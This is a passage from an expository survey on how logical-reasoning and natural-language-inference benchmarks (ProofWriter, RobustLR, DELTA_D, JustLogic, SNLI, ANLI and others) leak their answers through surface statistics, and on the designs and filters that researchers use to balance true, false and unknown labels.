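In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) generated new data with close variants of both methods and calculated how strongly each feature correlates with provability. A correlation of 0 means no linear link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Their datasets contain equal numbers of provable and unprovable questions at every reasoning depth from 0 to 6.

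| Feature | Rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | 0.437 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| Number of rules that conclude with the question | 0.486 | 0.090 |

Two of the five correlations change sign between the methods. The branching factor's correlation is slightly positive even in the rules-first data, although Zhang and colleagues found a falling curve in a dataset built by nearly the same procedure. The same feature can therefore predict "false" in one dataset and weakly predict "true" in another.

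The last row follows from how each method generates rules. Under rules-first sampling, each rule that concludes with the question is another chance to prove it. Under labels-first sampling, the program also adds rules that have false premises and conclude with false predicates, so the number of rules that conclude with the question is a weak predictor of the answer.

The link between the number of rules and the answer is more puzzling. Zhang and colleagues argue that it follows from monotonicity and should appear in any dataset not built specifically to avoid it. This explanation fits rules-first sampling well. But a labels-first program marks the question true or false before it writes any rules, and rejects every rule that would make a false question provable. Extra rules can't change the answer there, so the unfiltered output should show almost no link.

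The link probably arises when researchers select problems by depth, which they have to do because deep proofs are rare in random contexts. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of examples falls exponentially with proof depth, even when every context has 30 predicates, 30 rules and 3 facts. They measure the depth of a provable question as the number of rounds of rule application needed to reach it, and the depth of an unprovable question as the number of rounds until nothing new follows. A provable question of depth 3 can thus come from a context that keeps producing conclusions for eight rounds, while an unprovable one of depth 3 must come from a context that stops after three. At equal depth, the provable questions will tend to have richer contexts with more rules.

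This would also explain the negative correlation for facts. A labels-first context that runs for many rounds spreads its predicates over many levels, leaving few in the first level, where the facts are. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the depth of unprovable questions by searching backwards from the question, but their measure also treats the two answers differently. Some of the correlations in these datasets therefore come from logic and others from how researchers chose the examples.

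Similar cues exist outside logic puzzles. When every rule has one premise, a proof is a path of arrows from a fact to the question. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the version without arrowheads, where the task is to tell whether two points in a random network are connected. Points with many links are usually connected to each other, so a model can often guess correctly by counting links. This method fails on a network of two separate clusters whose points all have many links.

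Designers can look for such cues by giving a simple classifier only the counts. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark about Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places), includes such a baseline, which uses features such as the numbers of places, connections and starting tokens. *PetriBench* reports that these features alone did not reveal the answers, but the test cannot detect cues in features it leaves out.

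### Pairs of random formulas

The contexts so far consisted of facts and if-then rules. Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, found similar cues in pairs of formulas built with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The task is to say whether the left-hand formula entails the right-hand one. In the simplest procedure, a program alternates between sampling a pair that does and a pair that doesn't. The two answers are then equally frequent, but the formulas still differ:

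| Average over 50,000 pairs | Entails | Does not entail |
|---|---|---|
| Truth assignments satisfying the left formula | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Truth assignments satisfying the right formula | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Left formulas with "and" as main connective | 35% | 20% |
| Right formulas with "and" as main connective | 13% | 33% |
| Variables that occur only on the right | 0.80 | 1.39 |

A *truth assignment* sets each variable to true or false. Entailment requires the right formula to hold in every assignment that satisfies the left one, which is more likely when there are few such assignments.

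With two variables, p and q, there are four assignments and 2⁴ = 16 possible true/false patterns for a right-hand formula. As the left-hand formula, "p and q" is true in one assignment and entails 8 of the 16 patterns, while "p or q" is true in three and entails only 2. A guesser can therefore do well by looking at the main connectives. The number of rules predicts the answer for the same reason, because adding a sentence to a context joins it to the rest with "and", which lowers the number of satisfying assignments. Evans and colleagues removed most of these differences by building groups of four formulas in which each formula appears once with each answer.

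### The ratio of clauses to variables

A set of sentences S is *satisfiable* if at least one truth assignment makes all of them true. S entails a sentence H exactly when S together with the negation of H is unsatisfiable. Computer scientists have studied random satisfiability problems for decades, usually with *clauses* that join three variables by "or", where each variable is negated with probability one half.

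The main quantity is the ratio α = m/n of clauses to variables. Each new clause rules out some assignments, so satisfiability becomes less likely as α rises. The change is sudden for large problems, with almost all satisfiable below an α of about 4.26 and almost none above it. If a benchmark draws α from a wide range, a guesser who counts clauses and variables will usually be right.

Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, avoided this by drawing most of their problems from near the threshold. They adjusted the ratio α for each number of variables so that the probability of being satisfiable was between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that band, a guesser who knows α and the number of variables can be right at most 60% of the time. The problems are also harder to solve. When Richardson and Sabharwal converted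 RuleTaker's problems to the same format, a standard solver could solve the median one without trying a value for any variable.

Random problems at the threshold still contain cues to their answers, even though both answers are equally likely there. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown predicted the answers with about 70% accuracy from features that are quick to compute, and they argue that accuracy does not fall as the problems get larger. The clause-to-variable ratio does not help predict the answer at the threshold, so the useful features are finer details of how the clauses fit together.

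### What happens to unknown answers

In contexts with negated facts and rules, where all three answers are possible, adding sentences makes "unknown" less likely. A question remains unknown only if the context is satisfiable both with the question and with its negation. Each added sentence can rule out one of these possibilities, and because entailment is monotonic, no later sentence can restore it.

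In the four-predicate example, D is less likely to be unknown when there are more rules. Suppose that rules may also have the form "X implies not Y", which gives 24 possible rules, and that the program applies them only from premise to conclusion. With no rules, D is always unknown. With one rule, it is unknown in 22 of 24 cases (91.7%). There are 276 possible pairs of rules, of which 6 contradict themselves or the fact A, such as "A implies B" with "A implies not B". Among the other 270, D is true in 23, false in 24 and unknown in 223 (82.6%).

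Discarding contradictions leaves true and false slightly unequal because it removes one more true case than false cases. Given the fact A, the rule "A implies D" leads to a contradiction when the other rule is "D implies not A", but no other rule does this with "A implies not D".

Random three-variable clauses show the same trade-off on a larger scale. The *backbone* is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. The answer to a question about a backbone variable is true or false, and the answer for any other variable is unknown. *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* describes the backbone's size as zero below the threshold and substantial above it. The answer to nearly all questions about single variables is therefore unknown below the threshold, and most contexts above it are contradictory.

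Large, consistent contexts that settle the values of few variables can be very hard to find. *Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak* (2011) reports that only about 1 in 20,000 random formulas with a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.49 was satisfiable with a backbone of exactly ten variables. Such formulas are rare partly because contradictions are common at this ratio, and partly because the backbone must be one exact size.

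Generators that allow negation usually have to select their contexts, and this selection also shapes the data. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) generates random contexts from statements such as "all X are Y" and "no X are Y", and keeps only those that are consistent and in which every conclusion has a single smallest set of premises. The second condition excludes many dense contexts, since extra statements tend to create a second way to derive the same conclusion.

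A designer can still make "unknown" the answer to a third of all questions by computing what each context entails before choosing the questions. But if the program takes questions with unknown answers from whichever contexts have them, most of those questions will come from small contexts and most of the true and false ones from large contexts, so the number of rules will again predict the answer.

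## How generated benchmarks balance true, false and unknown answers

Designers of generated benchmarks balance the three answers in several ways, some of which guarantee much more than others.

### Equal counts, overall and at each depth

The simplest control is to make the three answers equally frequent in the whole dataset. This sets the majority baseline at one third but can leave other shortcuts in place. If every question whose answer is true came with 10 rules, every false one with 20 and every unknown one with 30, a program that only counts rules would still score 100%.

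Equal counts are nevertheless a common standard. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which evaluates a hybrid of neural and symbolic reasoning, uses equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers in its samples from ProofWriter and ProverQA. Its sample from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, keeps that dataset's mix of 63 true, 54 false and 65 unknown, so always answering "unknown" scores 35.7% on it.

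Equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers don't prevent a problem's context from containing traces of its answer. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds each ProverQA problem backwards. The program fixes the truth value of the question, picks a rule that leads to it, and uses a theorem prover to work out which premises the rule needs. It repeats this for each premise until the chain is long enough, and a language model then turns the formulas into sentences about a character. Because the context depends on the answer from the start, it could contain traces of the answer, though it doesn't necessarily.

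A stricter control equalises the answers at each reasoning depth. For each context in the depth-d version of RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues use one provable fact at each depth from 0 to d as a true question, and negate a conclusion of the same depth to make a false one. They then add an equal number of questions about facts that the program could not prove, and negate half of them. Each context supplies up to 4(d + 1) questions, half of them true and half false.

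The negated unprovable facts keep "not" from giving away the answer. In a context without any negation, the four types of question look like this:

| Question | Contains "not" | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable fact | no | true | true |
| Provable fact, negated | yes | false | false |
| Unprovable fact | no | false | unknown |
| Unprovable fact, negated | yes | true | unknown |

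With equal numbers of each question type, "not" occurs in half of the true questions and half of the false ones under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, the same questions are no longer balanced, because "not" occurs in every false question and in no true one.

Better sampling cannot fix this, because it follows from logic. A context made only of positive facts and positive rules is consistent with every positive statement being true, so it never entails a negated one. A question with "not" can therefore only be false or unknown, and a question without it can only be true or unknown. If a designer made the three answers equally common over such contexts, a guesser who answered "false" to every question with "not" and "true" to all others would score 66.7%.

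Half of RuleTaker's examples have contexts without negation. Tafjord and colleagues based the open-world version of ProofWriter on the same design and recomputed the answers, so a large part of that dataset probably has contexts that cannot entail negative statements. Allowing negation in the facts and in the conclusions of rules fixes this.

Matching by depth also has a weakness, because an unprovable statement has no proof whose steps a program could count. Designers need a substitute, and Clark and colleagues use the depth at which the attempted proof fails. When designers measure depth differently for the two answers, selecting equal numbers at each depth can create a link between the number of rules and the answer, as probably happened in Vompa and Tammet's data.

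### Every answer from the same context

A designer can remove all such links with the context at once by drawing equal numbers of true, false and unknown questions from every single context. Let g be any feature of a context K, such as its number of rules. If each context supplies the three answers equally often, p(answer | K) = 1/3 for every K, and therefore

p(answer | g = v) = Σ p(K | g = v) · p(answer | K) = 1/3 · Σ p(K | g = v) = 1/3,

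where the sums run over all contexts with g = v.

The proof holds for any g, including the number of facts, the branching factor, any combination of these, and even the exact text of the context, so the designer doesn't need to know which features are informative. However, the generator has to discard contexts that cannot supply all three answers, which changes the kinds of context in the dataset but not the answers that go with them.

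The guarantee holds for a guesser who sees one question at a time. If a context's true and false questions were in the training set and its unknown question in the test set, a model that remembered the first two answers could infer the third. Clark and colleagues avoid this by placing each context in only one of the training, development and test sets.

A program can also balance the answers on average with one question per context if it builds the context first and then chooses the answer at random. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows this order. Its program assembles an argument from one to seven standard inference patterns, then asks about the argument's conclusion (true), its negation (false) or an unrelated sentence (unknown). As long as this choice doesn't depend on the argument, only chance can link features of the context to the answer.

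Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *RobustLR*, combine balance within each context with a version of Zhang and colleagues' labels-first sampling:

1. The program draws 10 to 30 statements, such as "Charlie is tall" or "Mary is the daughter of Gary", and arranges them in levels. It negates each one with probability n₁.
2. It marks each statement 1 (provable) or 0 (not provable) at random.
3. For each statement above the first level, it writes a rule with one or two premises from the level below that have the same mark. It joins two premises with "and" or "or". If the rule doesn't fit any permitted form, the program drops it and marks the statement 0.
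4. The first-level statements marked 1 become the facts.
5. The program picks a statement as the question. A statement marked 0 is unknown. A statement marked 1 is true, unless the program negates it, which it does with probability n₂ and which makes the answer false.

Negating a true question makes it false, so Sanyal and colleagues could give every context exactly as many true questions as false ones. Negation can't balance the number of unknown questions, so the program generates more contexts than it needs and discards those with lopsided answers. This balances the unknown questions only approximately.

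For a version of the data with only true and false questions, Sanyal and colleagues conclude that "it is not possible to learn any statistic of the data". The proof above shows this only for statistics of the context.

### Features of the context, the question or both

Suppose a context has just two questions, "Erin is kind", which is true, and "Erin is not kind", which is false. The answers are balanced within the context, but if every context in the dataset follows this pattern, a guesser can ignore the contexts and score 100% by answering "false" whenever a question contains "not".

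How close RobustLR comes to this depends on n₁, the probability of negating a statement in the first step. The word "not" appears in a share n₁ of the true and unknown questions and 1 − n₁ of the false ones, since negating a negated statement removes the word. With n₁ = 0.2 and equal numbers of each answer, guessing "false" when "not" appears and "true" otherwise would score (80 + 80)/3 = 53.3%. The cue disappears only at n₁ = 0.5. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the answers against seven counts, including the number of negations in the question, and saw no significant bias, so n₁ was presumably near 0.5.

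It helps to sort features by the part of the example a guesser has to read:

| Feature of | Examples | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The context only | number of rules, number of facts, branching factor | equal answers for every context |
| The question only | "not", length, choice of words | equal answers for every question |
| Both together | whether the question's words occur in the context, how many rules conclude with the question | neither of these |

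The same proof, with questions in place of contexts, applies to the remedy for question-only features. If each question has the answers true, false and unknown equally often, across different contexts, its text alone cannot help a model guess the answer.

Neither remedy removes joint features. In Vompa and Tammet's rules-first data, for example, the number of rules that conclude with the question was the best of five predictors. Two questions about the same context can differ in this number, so it can still predict the answer when answers are balanced within each context. A designer cannot remove every joint feature, because the correct answer is itself a joint feature.

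### Four formulas in four pairs

Evans and colleagues applied both remedies at once to their pairs of logical formulas, which have only two answers, "entails" and "does not entail". Their program first collects pairs in which the left formula A entails the right formula B. It then searches for two such pairs, (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂), where A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. Each group of four formulas gives four examples. In one group, A₁ is "p" and A₂ is "not p and not q":

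| | B₁: p or q | B₂: not q |
|---|---|---|
| **A₁: p** | entails | does not entail |
| **A₂: not p and not q** | does not entail | entails |

Every row and every column contains each answer once. The length of a formula, its connectives and its number of satisfying truth assignments therefore have exactly the same distribution for both answers. For example, "and" is the main connective of 49% of left formulas for both answers. The design also excludes contradictions on the left, because they entail every formula, and tautologies on the right, because every formula entails them.

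A program that scores the two formulas in a pair separately and adds the scores can never get a whole group right. The two entailing pairs contain the same four formulas as the two non-entailing pairs, so the combined score of the two pairs is the same in each case. The entailing pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold while the non-entailing pairs both score below it.

Evans and colleagues used two *bag-of-words* models to test what shortcuts remained. Both models average the learned vectors of the symbols in each formula, which discards the symbols' order and the formula's structure. One model adds up the evidence from the two formulas, while the other passes both averages through a small neural network that can combine them.

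| Model | Easy test (5,000 pairs) | Hard test (5,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, additive | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Bag of words, neural network | 57.1% | 51.0% |

The network scores 57.1% on the easy test, far above the 50% expected from guessing, so some joint cue remains there. It scores 51.0% on the hard test, where the formulas have about three times as many connectives, and this is within the range of chance. The only crude difference that Evans and colleagues still found was in the number of variables that occur only on the right. This number averages 1.25 in entailing pairs and 1.60 in the others, a smaller gap than in pairs sampled without this design. Part of this gap comes from logic, since a left formula doesn't constrain variables it doesn't contain.

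Two of their other test sets lack the full guarantee. These are the "massive" test, with up to 26 variables, and a set of 100 examples based on logic textbooks. For both, they altered the right formula of an entailing pair until the entailment failed. The left formula still appears with both answers, but the altered formulas could differ in form from the originals. The network scored 49.9% on the massive test and 56.0% on the textbook set, though the second score could easily be chance with only 100 examples.

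The design extends to three answers, although ProofWriter, RobustLR, DELTA_D and JustLogic do not use it. It needs three contexts and three questions:

| Context | Ada is kind | Ada is tall | Ada is calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is kind. Ada is not tall. | true | false | unknown |
| Ada is tall. Ada is not calm. | unknown | true | false |
| Ada is calm. Ada is not kind. | false | unknown | true |

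No feature of the context alone or the question alone helps predict the answer here. But a program can identify every unknown question just by checking whether the question's adjective occurs in the context. If it guesses between "true" and "false" on the others, its expected score is 66.7%.

### How DELTA_D was built

DELTA_D is a useful case to follow in full because Poulis and colleagues drew all three answers from each context and also published figures on the wording of the questions. They generated it as follows:

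1. A grammar with a probability for each construction produces a random context from a pool of names, adjectives and verbs. A context has 3 to 14 rules and 1 to 12 facts, with larger ranges for deeper datasets.
2. A reasoning program checks that the context is consistent and lists what follows from it. The generator discards contexts for which this takes more than five seconds.
3. The generator looks for true, false and unknown questions for every depth up to the dataset's limit, and discards the context if any are missing.
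4. Templates turn the context and the questions into English, and a grammar checker corrects the result.

A context with depth limit d has 3(d + 1) questions. Poulis and colleagues used limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 at four levels of sentence complexity, with 2,000 contexts for each combination. This gives 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6) × 2,000 × 4 = 384,000 questions.

Poulis and colleagues measure a question's depth by the smallest number of facts and rules needed to settle it. A true question is a statement from the list with the required depth. For a false question, the generator either negates a true one or constructs a statement that contradicts the context. Suppose the context says that Anne admires no one and that people who admire no one like only quiet people. Then "Anne likes someone who is not quiet" is false. They also considered starting with an inconsistent context, removing a sentence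 to make it consistent, and using that sentence as a false question. They rejected this method because it requires too many slow calls to the reasoning program.

For an unknown question, the grammar produces a new random statement. The generator accepts it if it is consistent with the context and not on the list of conclusions. But in a logic with "or", every context entails infinitely many statements. For example, "Anne is red" entails "Anne is red or green" and "Anne is red or cold". A finite list cannot contain them all, so the generator may label some statements "unknown" even though they follow from the context. When Poulis and colleagues told their trained model that Anne is red and green, it answered "unknown" to "Anne is red or green". The model may have learned this from wrong labels, or it may have failed to learn what "or" means.

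The proof for context-only features applies to DELTA_D in full, but for the questions Poulis and colleagues could only reduce the differences:

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "not" | 52.39% | 50.71% | 46.60% |
| Mean length in words | 10.85 | 8.97 | 10.34 |

Someone who looks only at whether "not" appears does best by answering "true" when it does and "unknown" when it doesn't. This rule is right for 52.39% of the true questions, none of the false ones and 100 − 46.60 = 53.40% of the unknown ones. Its overall score is (52.39 + 53.40)/3 = 35.3%, only two points above the 33.3% expected from chance.

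The mean lengths do not allow a similar calculation, because how well length predicts the answer depends on the whole distribution. If all true questions had 10 words, and half of the false ones had 5 and half 15, the means would be equal but length would still separate the two answers perfectly. Conversely, a difference in means matters little if lengths vary widely. If the lengths for each answer followed a bell curve around DELTA_D's means, the best guess from length would be correct about 38% of the time with a standard deviation of 5 words, and about 46% with a standard deviation of 2 words. Either would make length a stronger cue than "not". The actual accuracy could be calculated from a count of questions at each length for each answer.

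Poulis and colleagues also list depth among the features they balanced, which is correct for true and false questions. An unknown question has no depth under their definition, because no set of facts and rules settles it. A diagram in an earlier version of the paper, Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2023), *Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts*, lists a true question and a false question for each depth, along with an unknown question marked "na". The numbers of true, false and unknown questions match, but nothing ensures that an unknown question is as closely connected to the context as a true or false question of depth 5.

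### Why unknown is the hardest answer to balance

Negating a true question gives a false one with almost the same words, and answering either one requires the same facts and rules. Negating a true or false question cannot produce an unknown one, so unknown questions have no such matched counterpart, and each way of generating them tends to leave its own statistical artefacts.

DELTA_D takes its unknown questions from random statements. The grammar draws the words for these statements from the whole pool, but each context uses only part of that pool, so an unknown question may mention people or properties that never occur in the context. True and false questions are usually about things the context mentions. A model can therefore identify many unknown questions by comparing their words with the context's, without applying any rules. Poulis and colleagues suspected that their model had learned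 this shortcut when it did badly on ProofWriter's unknown questions, which use words from the context.

The unknown questions in ProofWriter come from RuleTaker's method for unprovable facts. Clark and colleagues drew half of these facts from the conclusions of rules whose premises could not all be proved, and half from other unprovable facts. To label a question from the first group correctly, a model has to determine that a relevant rule does not apply. Questions in RobustLR are similar, because its program usually writes rules for unprovable statements too and gives those rules unprovable premises.

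JustLogic takes its sentences from a collection of about a million general statements, such as "dogs are capable of barking". For an unknown question, the program picks a sentence on the same topic as the conclusion, but excludes every sentence that the argument already uses. The sentence in a question therefore occurs in the context exactly when the answer is true or false. If the three answers are equally frequent, answering "unknown" when the sentence is absent and guessing between "true" and "false" when it is present gives 66.7% accuracy on average.

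JustLogic's wording contains a further cue. Templates such as "The claim that … holds true" appear in 94.2% of true questions and 99.1% of false ones, but only 37.9% of unknown ones. Chen and colleagues report that a rule using both cues, without any reasoning, scores 79.6% on the test set. The best non-reasoning model they tested scored 65.6%, and their 18 human participants averaged 73.0%.

A designer can avoid such differences by changing the context and keeping the question the same, as Sanyal and colleagues do in a set of edited examples. In the original context, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is true. If the rule instead requires Charlie to be "tall and round", the answer becomes unknown, and adding the fact that Charlie is round makes it true again. A model can't tell these versions apart by the question's wording, and even the unknown version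 has a rule about Erin's kindness.

These edits do not produce equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers, however. Each original and its six edited versions with "and" include four questions whose answer is "unknown", so always answering "unknown" is right 57% of the time. Sanyal and colleagues therefore report a weighted F1 score, which accounts for this imbalance.

Qi and colleagues use their theorem prover to add distractions that are close to the proof but don't affect it. One example is a rule that a key fact is true if exactly one of two other statements is true. The context makes one of these statements true and leaves the other unknown, so the rule proves nothing. With distractions like this, the presence of a rule about the question no longer shows that the question has a definite answer.

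### What the benchmarks report about balance

The datasets are hard to compare because the published information about them varies so much. The counts below for FOLIO and ProverQA describe the samples in *Prove What You Can*.

| Benchmark | Answer counts | Relation between context and answer | Figures on surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, open world | described as equal, but about 40% unknown in the deepest test set | several questions per context, answers recomputed from a closed-world design | 37.0% for GPT-4 without the context |
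| RobustLR | true and false exactly equal, unknown roughly so | near-equal answers within each context | no significant bias in plots of seven counts |
| DELTA_D | one third each | equal answers within each context | shares of "not" and mean lengths |
| FOLIO | 63 true, 54 false, 65 unknown | experts wrote the problems | 40.0% for GPT-4 without the context |
| ProverQA | equal in a sample of 210 | program fixes the answer, then builds the context | – |
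| JustLogic | chance level given as one third | program builds the context, then picks the question | 79.6% for a rule without reasoning, 33.7% for GPT-4 without the context |

The GPT-4 scores come from Chen and colleagues' test of whether models could answer from general knowledge. They removed the contexts, gave GPT-4 a few examples and told it to answer from what it knew. JustLogic looks almost free of cues by this measure, but the result also depends on the model. In the same test, Llama 3 70B scored 24.7% on ProofWriter, 43.3% on FOLIO and 39.0% on JustLogic.

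JustLogic's template figures show how much this test can miss. A guesser who sees only the question could answer "unknown" whenever there is no template, which is right for 62.1% of the unknown questions. Whenever there is a template, the guesser could give the answer for which 99.1% of questions have one. If the three answers were equally common, this strategy would score (62.1 + 99.1)/3 = 53.7%, 20 points more than GPT-4. A few examples would rarely reveal this cue, but a trained classifier could easily learn it.

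## How human-written benchmarks are filtered, rewritten and rebalanced

A program can generate as many questions as a designer needs and compute the answer to each. Human-written questions are expensive, and a program can't compute their answers, so designers change how people write the questions or repair the dataset afterwards. Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2022, and researchers tested them on models such as BERT and RoBERTa, so the reported scores don't show how well current systems perform.

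### Statements made from reading-comprehension answers

SNLI's workers left cues partly because they had to write a sentence to fit a given answer. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, avoided this by reusing reading-comprehension data, which people had written for another purpose:

1. Take a passage, a question about it and an answer, such as "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz".
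2. Combine the question and the answer into a statement, "Liz called Taylor". A neural network does this after training on about 100,000 conversions by people.
3. Label the statement as following from the passage if the answer is correct, and as not following if the answer is wrong or the passage doesn't contain one.

Five reading-comprehension datasets yielded over 500,000 examples. The method can't distinguish false statements from unknown ones, because a wrong answer can produce either. Even an unanswerable question can produce a false statement. For example, if a passage says only that a score was negative, the exact score is unknown, but the statement that it was 10 is false.

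Demszky and colleagues looked for SNLI's cues in 2,000 examples based on multiple-choice questions about film plots, half made from correct options and half from wrong ones. Unlike in SNLI, negation words did not mark the statements that don't follow, and length had little or no link to the label. The labels were not fully reliable, especially for wrong options. Human raters judged over 90% of the statements from correct options more likely true than false, but only about 80% of those from wrong options unlikely to be true.

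If a question's author made a wrong option less plausible than the right one, a reader may still be able to spot it without the passage. Demszky and colleagues did not train a classifier on the statements alone, nor did they test whether their data helped models on other benchmarks. SciTail, whose builders had experts convert science questions in a similar way, gives an indirect estimate of how much the statements alone give away. In the 2018 audit, they gave away far less than SNLI's, though SciTail is also much smaller. An advantage of the method is that the converted data can require more reading. Of 100 examples made from English exams, 85 required combining several sentences, compared with 2 of 100 from MNLI.

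### Dropping the examples that weak classifiers predict

*Adversarial filtering* uses a model to find examples that are too easy, then removes or replaces them. In early versions, a language model wrote wrong answers and a classifier screened out the ones it recognised. This required retraining the classifier in every round, and the remaining answers could still be recognisable as machine-written. *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of pronoun puzzles, introduced AFLite, an algorithm that needs less computation and only removes existing examples.

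Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on their numbers, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Do this 64 times with different draws.
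3. Give each example a *predictability score*, the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

The designer doesn't have to name any cue in advance. The filter removed about five sixths of SNLI's training examples.

| | Full SNLI (550,000) | Random sample (92,000) | Filtered (92,000) |
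|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, question only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random sample shows that the smaller training set explains only a little of the drop. On MNLI, filtering lowered the question-only score from 60.3% to 44.4%.

Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 examples, a third of the full data, and tested it on other benchmarks. The clearest gains were on HANS, a test in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although every word matches. On the three kinds of HANS question whose answer is "does not follow", training on the filtered set instead of the full data raised accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. On seven other groups of test questions,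 accuracy changed by less than three points.

### One round on ten questions

A small example shows how the filter works and how it can create a new cue. The example dataset has ten questions, five true and five false, each with its own context. The weak classifier groups questions only by whether they contain "outdoors", "sleeping" or neither, then predicts the most common answer among the other questions in the same group. The program holds out each question once instead of drawing many random samples.

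| | Question | Answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The people are outdoors. | true | true | removed |
| 2 | The child is outdoors. | true | true | removed |
| 3 | The dogs are outdoors. | true | true | removed |
| 4 | The man is sleeping. | false | false | removed |
| 5 | The dog is not sleeping. | false | false | removed |
| 6 | The baby is not sleeping. | false | false | removed |
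| 7 | The boy is not wearing a hat. | true | false | kept |
| 8 | The car is not moving. | true | false | kept |
| 9 | The girl is holding a ball. | false | true | kept |
| 10 | The woman is singing. | false | true | kept |

Question 7 is grouped with questions 8, 9 and 10. Two of those have the answer "false" and one has the answer "true", so the classifier wrongly predicts "false" for question 7.

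The ten questions were balanced for "not", which occurred in two true questions and two false ones, so a guesser who looked only at this word would have scored 50%. In the four questions left after filtering, both true questions contain "not" and neither false one does, so the same guesser now scores 100%. The filter removed two cues but created this stronger one, because the false questions with "not" also happened to contain "sleeping" and were removed.

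A second round would catch the new cue if the classifier could detect "not", but it would also remove the last four questions. A cue that the classifier can't detect would remain. AFLite reduces both problems by using rich numerical descriptions, many rounds and a large dataset, but it does not enforce balance for any feature. Filtered SNLI has many more unknown questions than false ones, so always answering "unknown" must score above one third. The question-only score of 48.5% therefore overstates how much the wording still reveals about the answers.

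### What a filtered test measures

People also scored about ten points lower on the filtered version of SNLI. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. For example, "A man giving a speech" is labelled "unknown" for a context about an older gentleman speaking at a podium. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove questions that are easy for good reasons.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the test questions of four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all the models on each filtered set. On MNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The stronger the filter, the less the original human labellers agreed about the remaining questions. Each model also tended to fall several places in the ranking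 when it was the filter, and none rose.

The ranking of the models changed depending on the filter. Part of this variation is noise, since scores on the most strongly filtered sets were between 35% and 45%, where a few questions can change the order. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filter models, which might make the ranking fairer but would not remove the ambiguous questions. For those questions, they suggest collecting more human judgements and asking models to predict how people's answers are split.

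### Questions written to fool a model

From the start, ANLI's writers tried to write questions that a model would get wrong. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave each answer, and they earned a bonus for questions that it got wrong and that passed the human check. Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, each with a stronger model. The first round used a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds used several RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The training data for these models included the questions from earlier rounds.

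The model was harder to fool in the second round than in the first. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of questions to 8.1%, while the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The third round added news, fiction and other genres, and the error rate rose slightly to 8.6%.

| RoBERTa's input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and question, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
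| Question only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Question only, SNLI and MNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |

"All data" means SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. ANLI's test sets have equal numbers of each answer, so chance is 33.3%. The last row shows that cues learned from SNLI and MNLI were useless on ANLI. This is expected, because the models the writers were trying to fool had learned those cues too and would have answered questions containing them correctly. But a question-only model trained partly on ANLI scored 9 to 16 points above chance, so the writers had left new cues of their own. In the second and third rounds, reading the context added less than three points, so a RoBERTa score of 44% there is little evidence of reasoning.

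To test ANLI's value as training data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of an SNLI and MNLI training set with ANLI questions, keeping the size the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on ANLI's first round and hardly changed on SNLI and MNLI. Adding ANLI to the other data raised accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but changed accuracy on a negation test by less than a point. The numerical gain is consistent with what the ANLI writers produced, since 38% of a sample of 500 first-round questions involved numbers or quantities.

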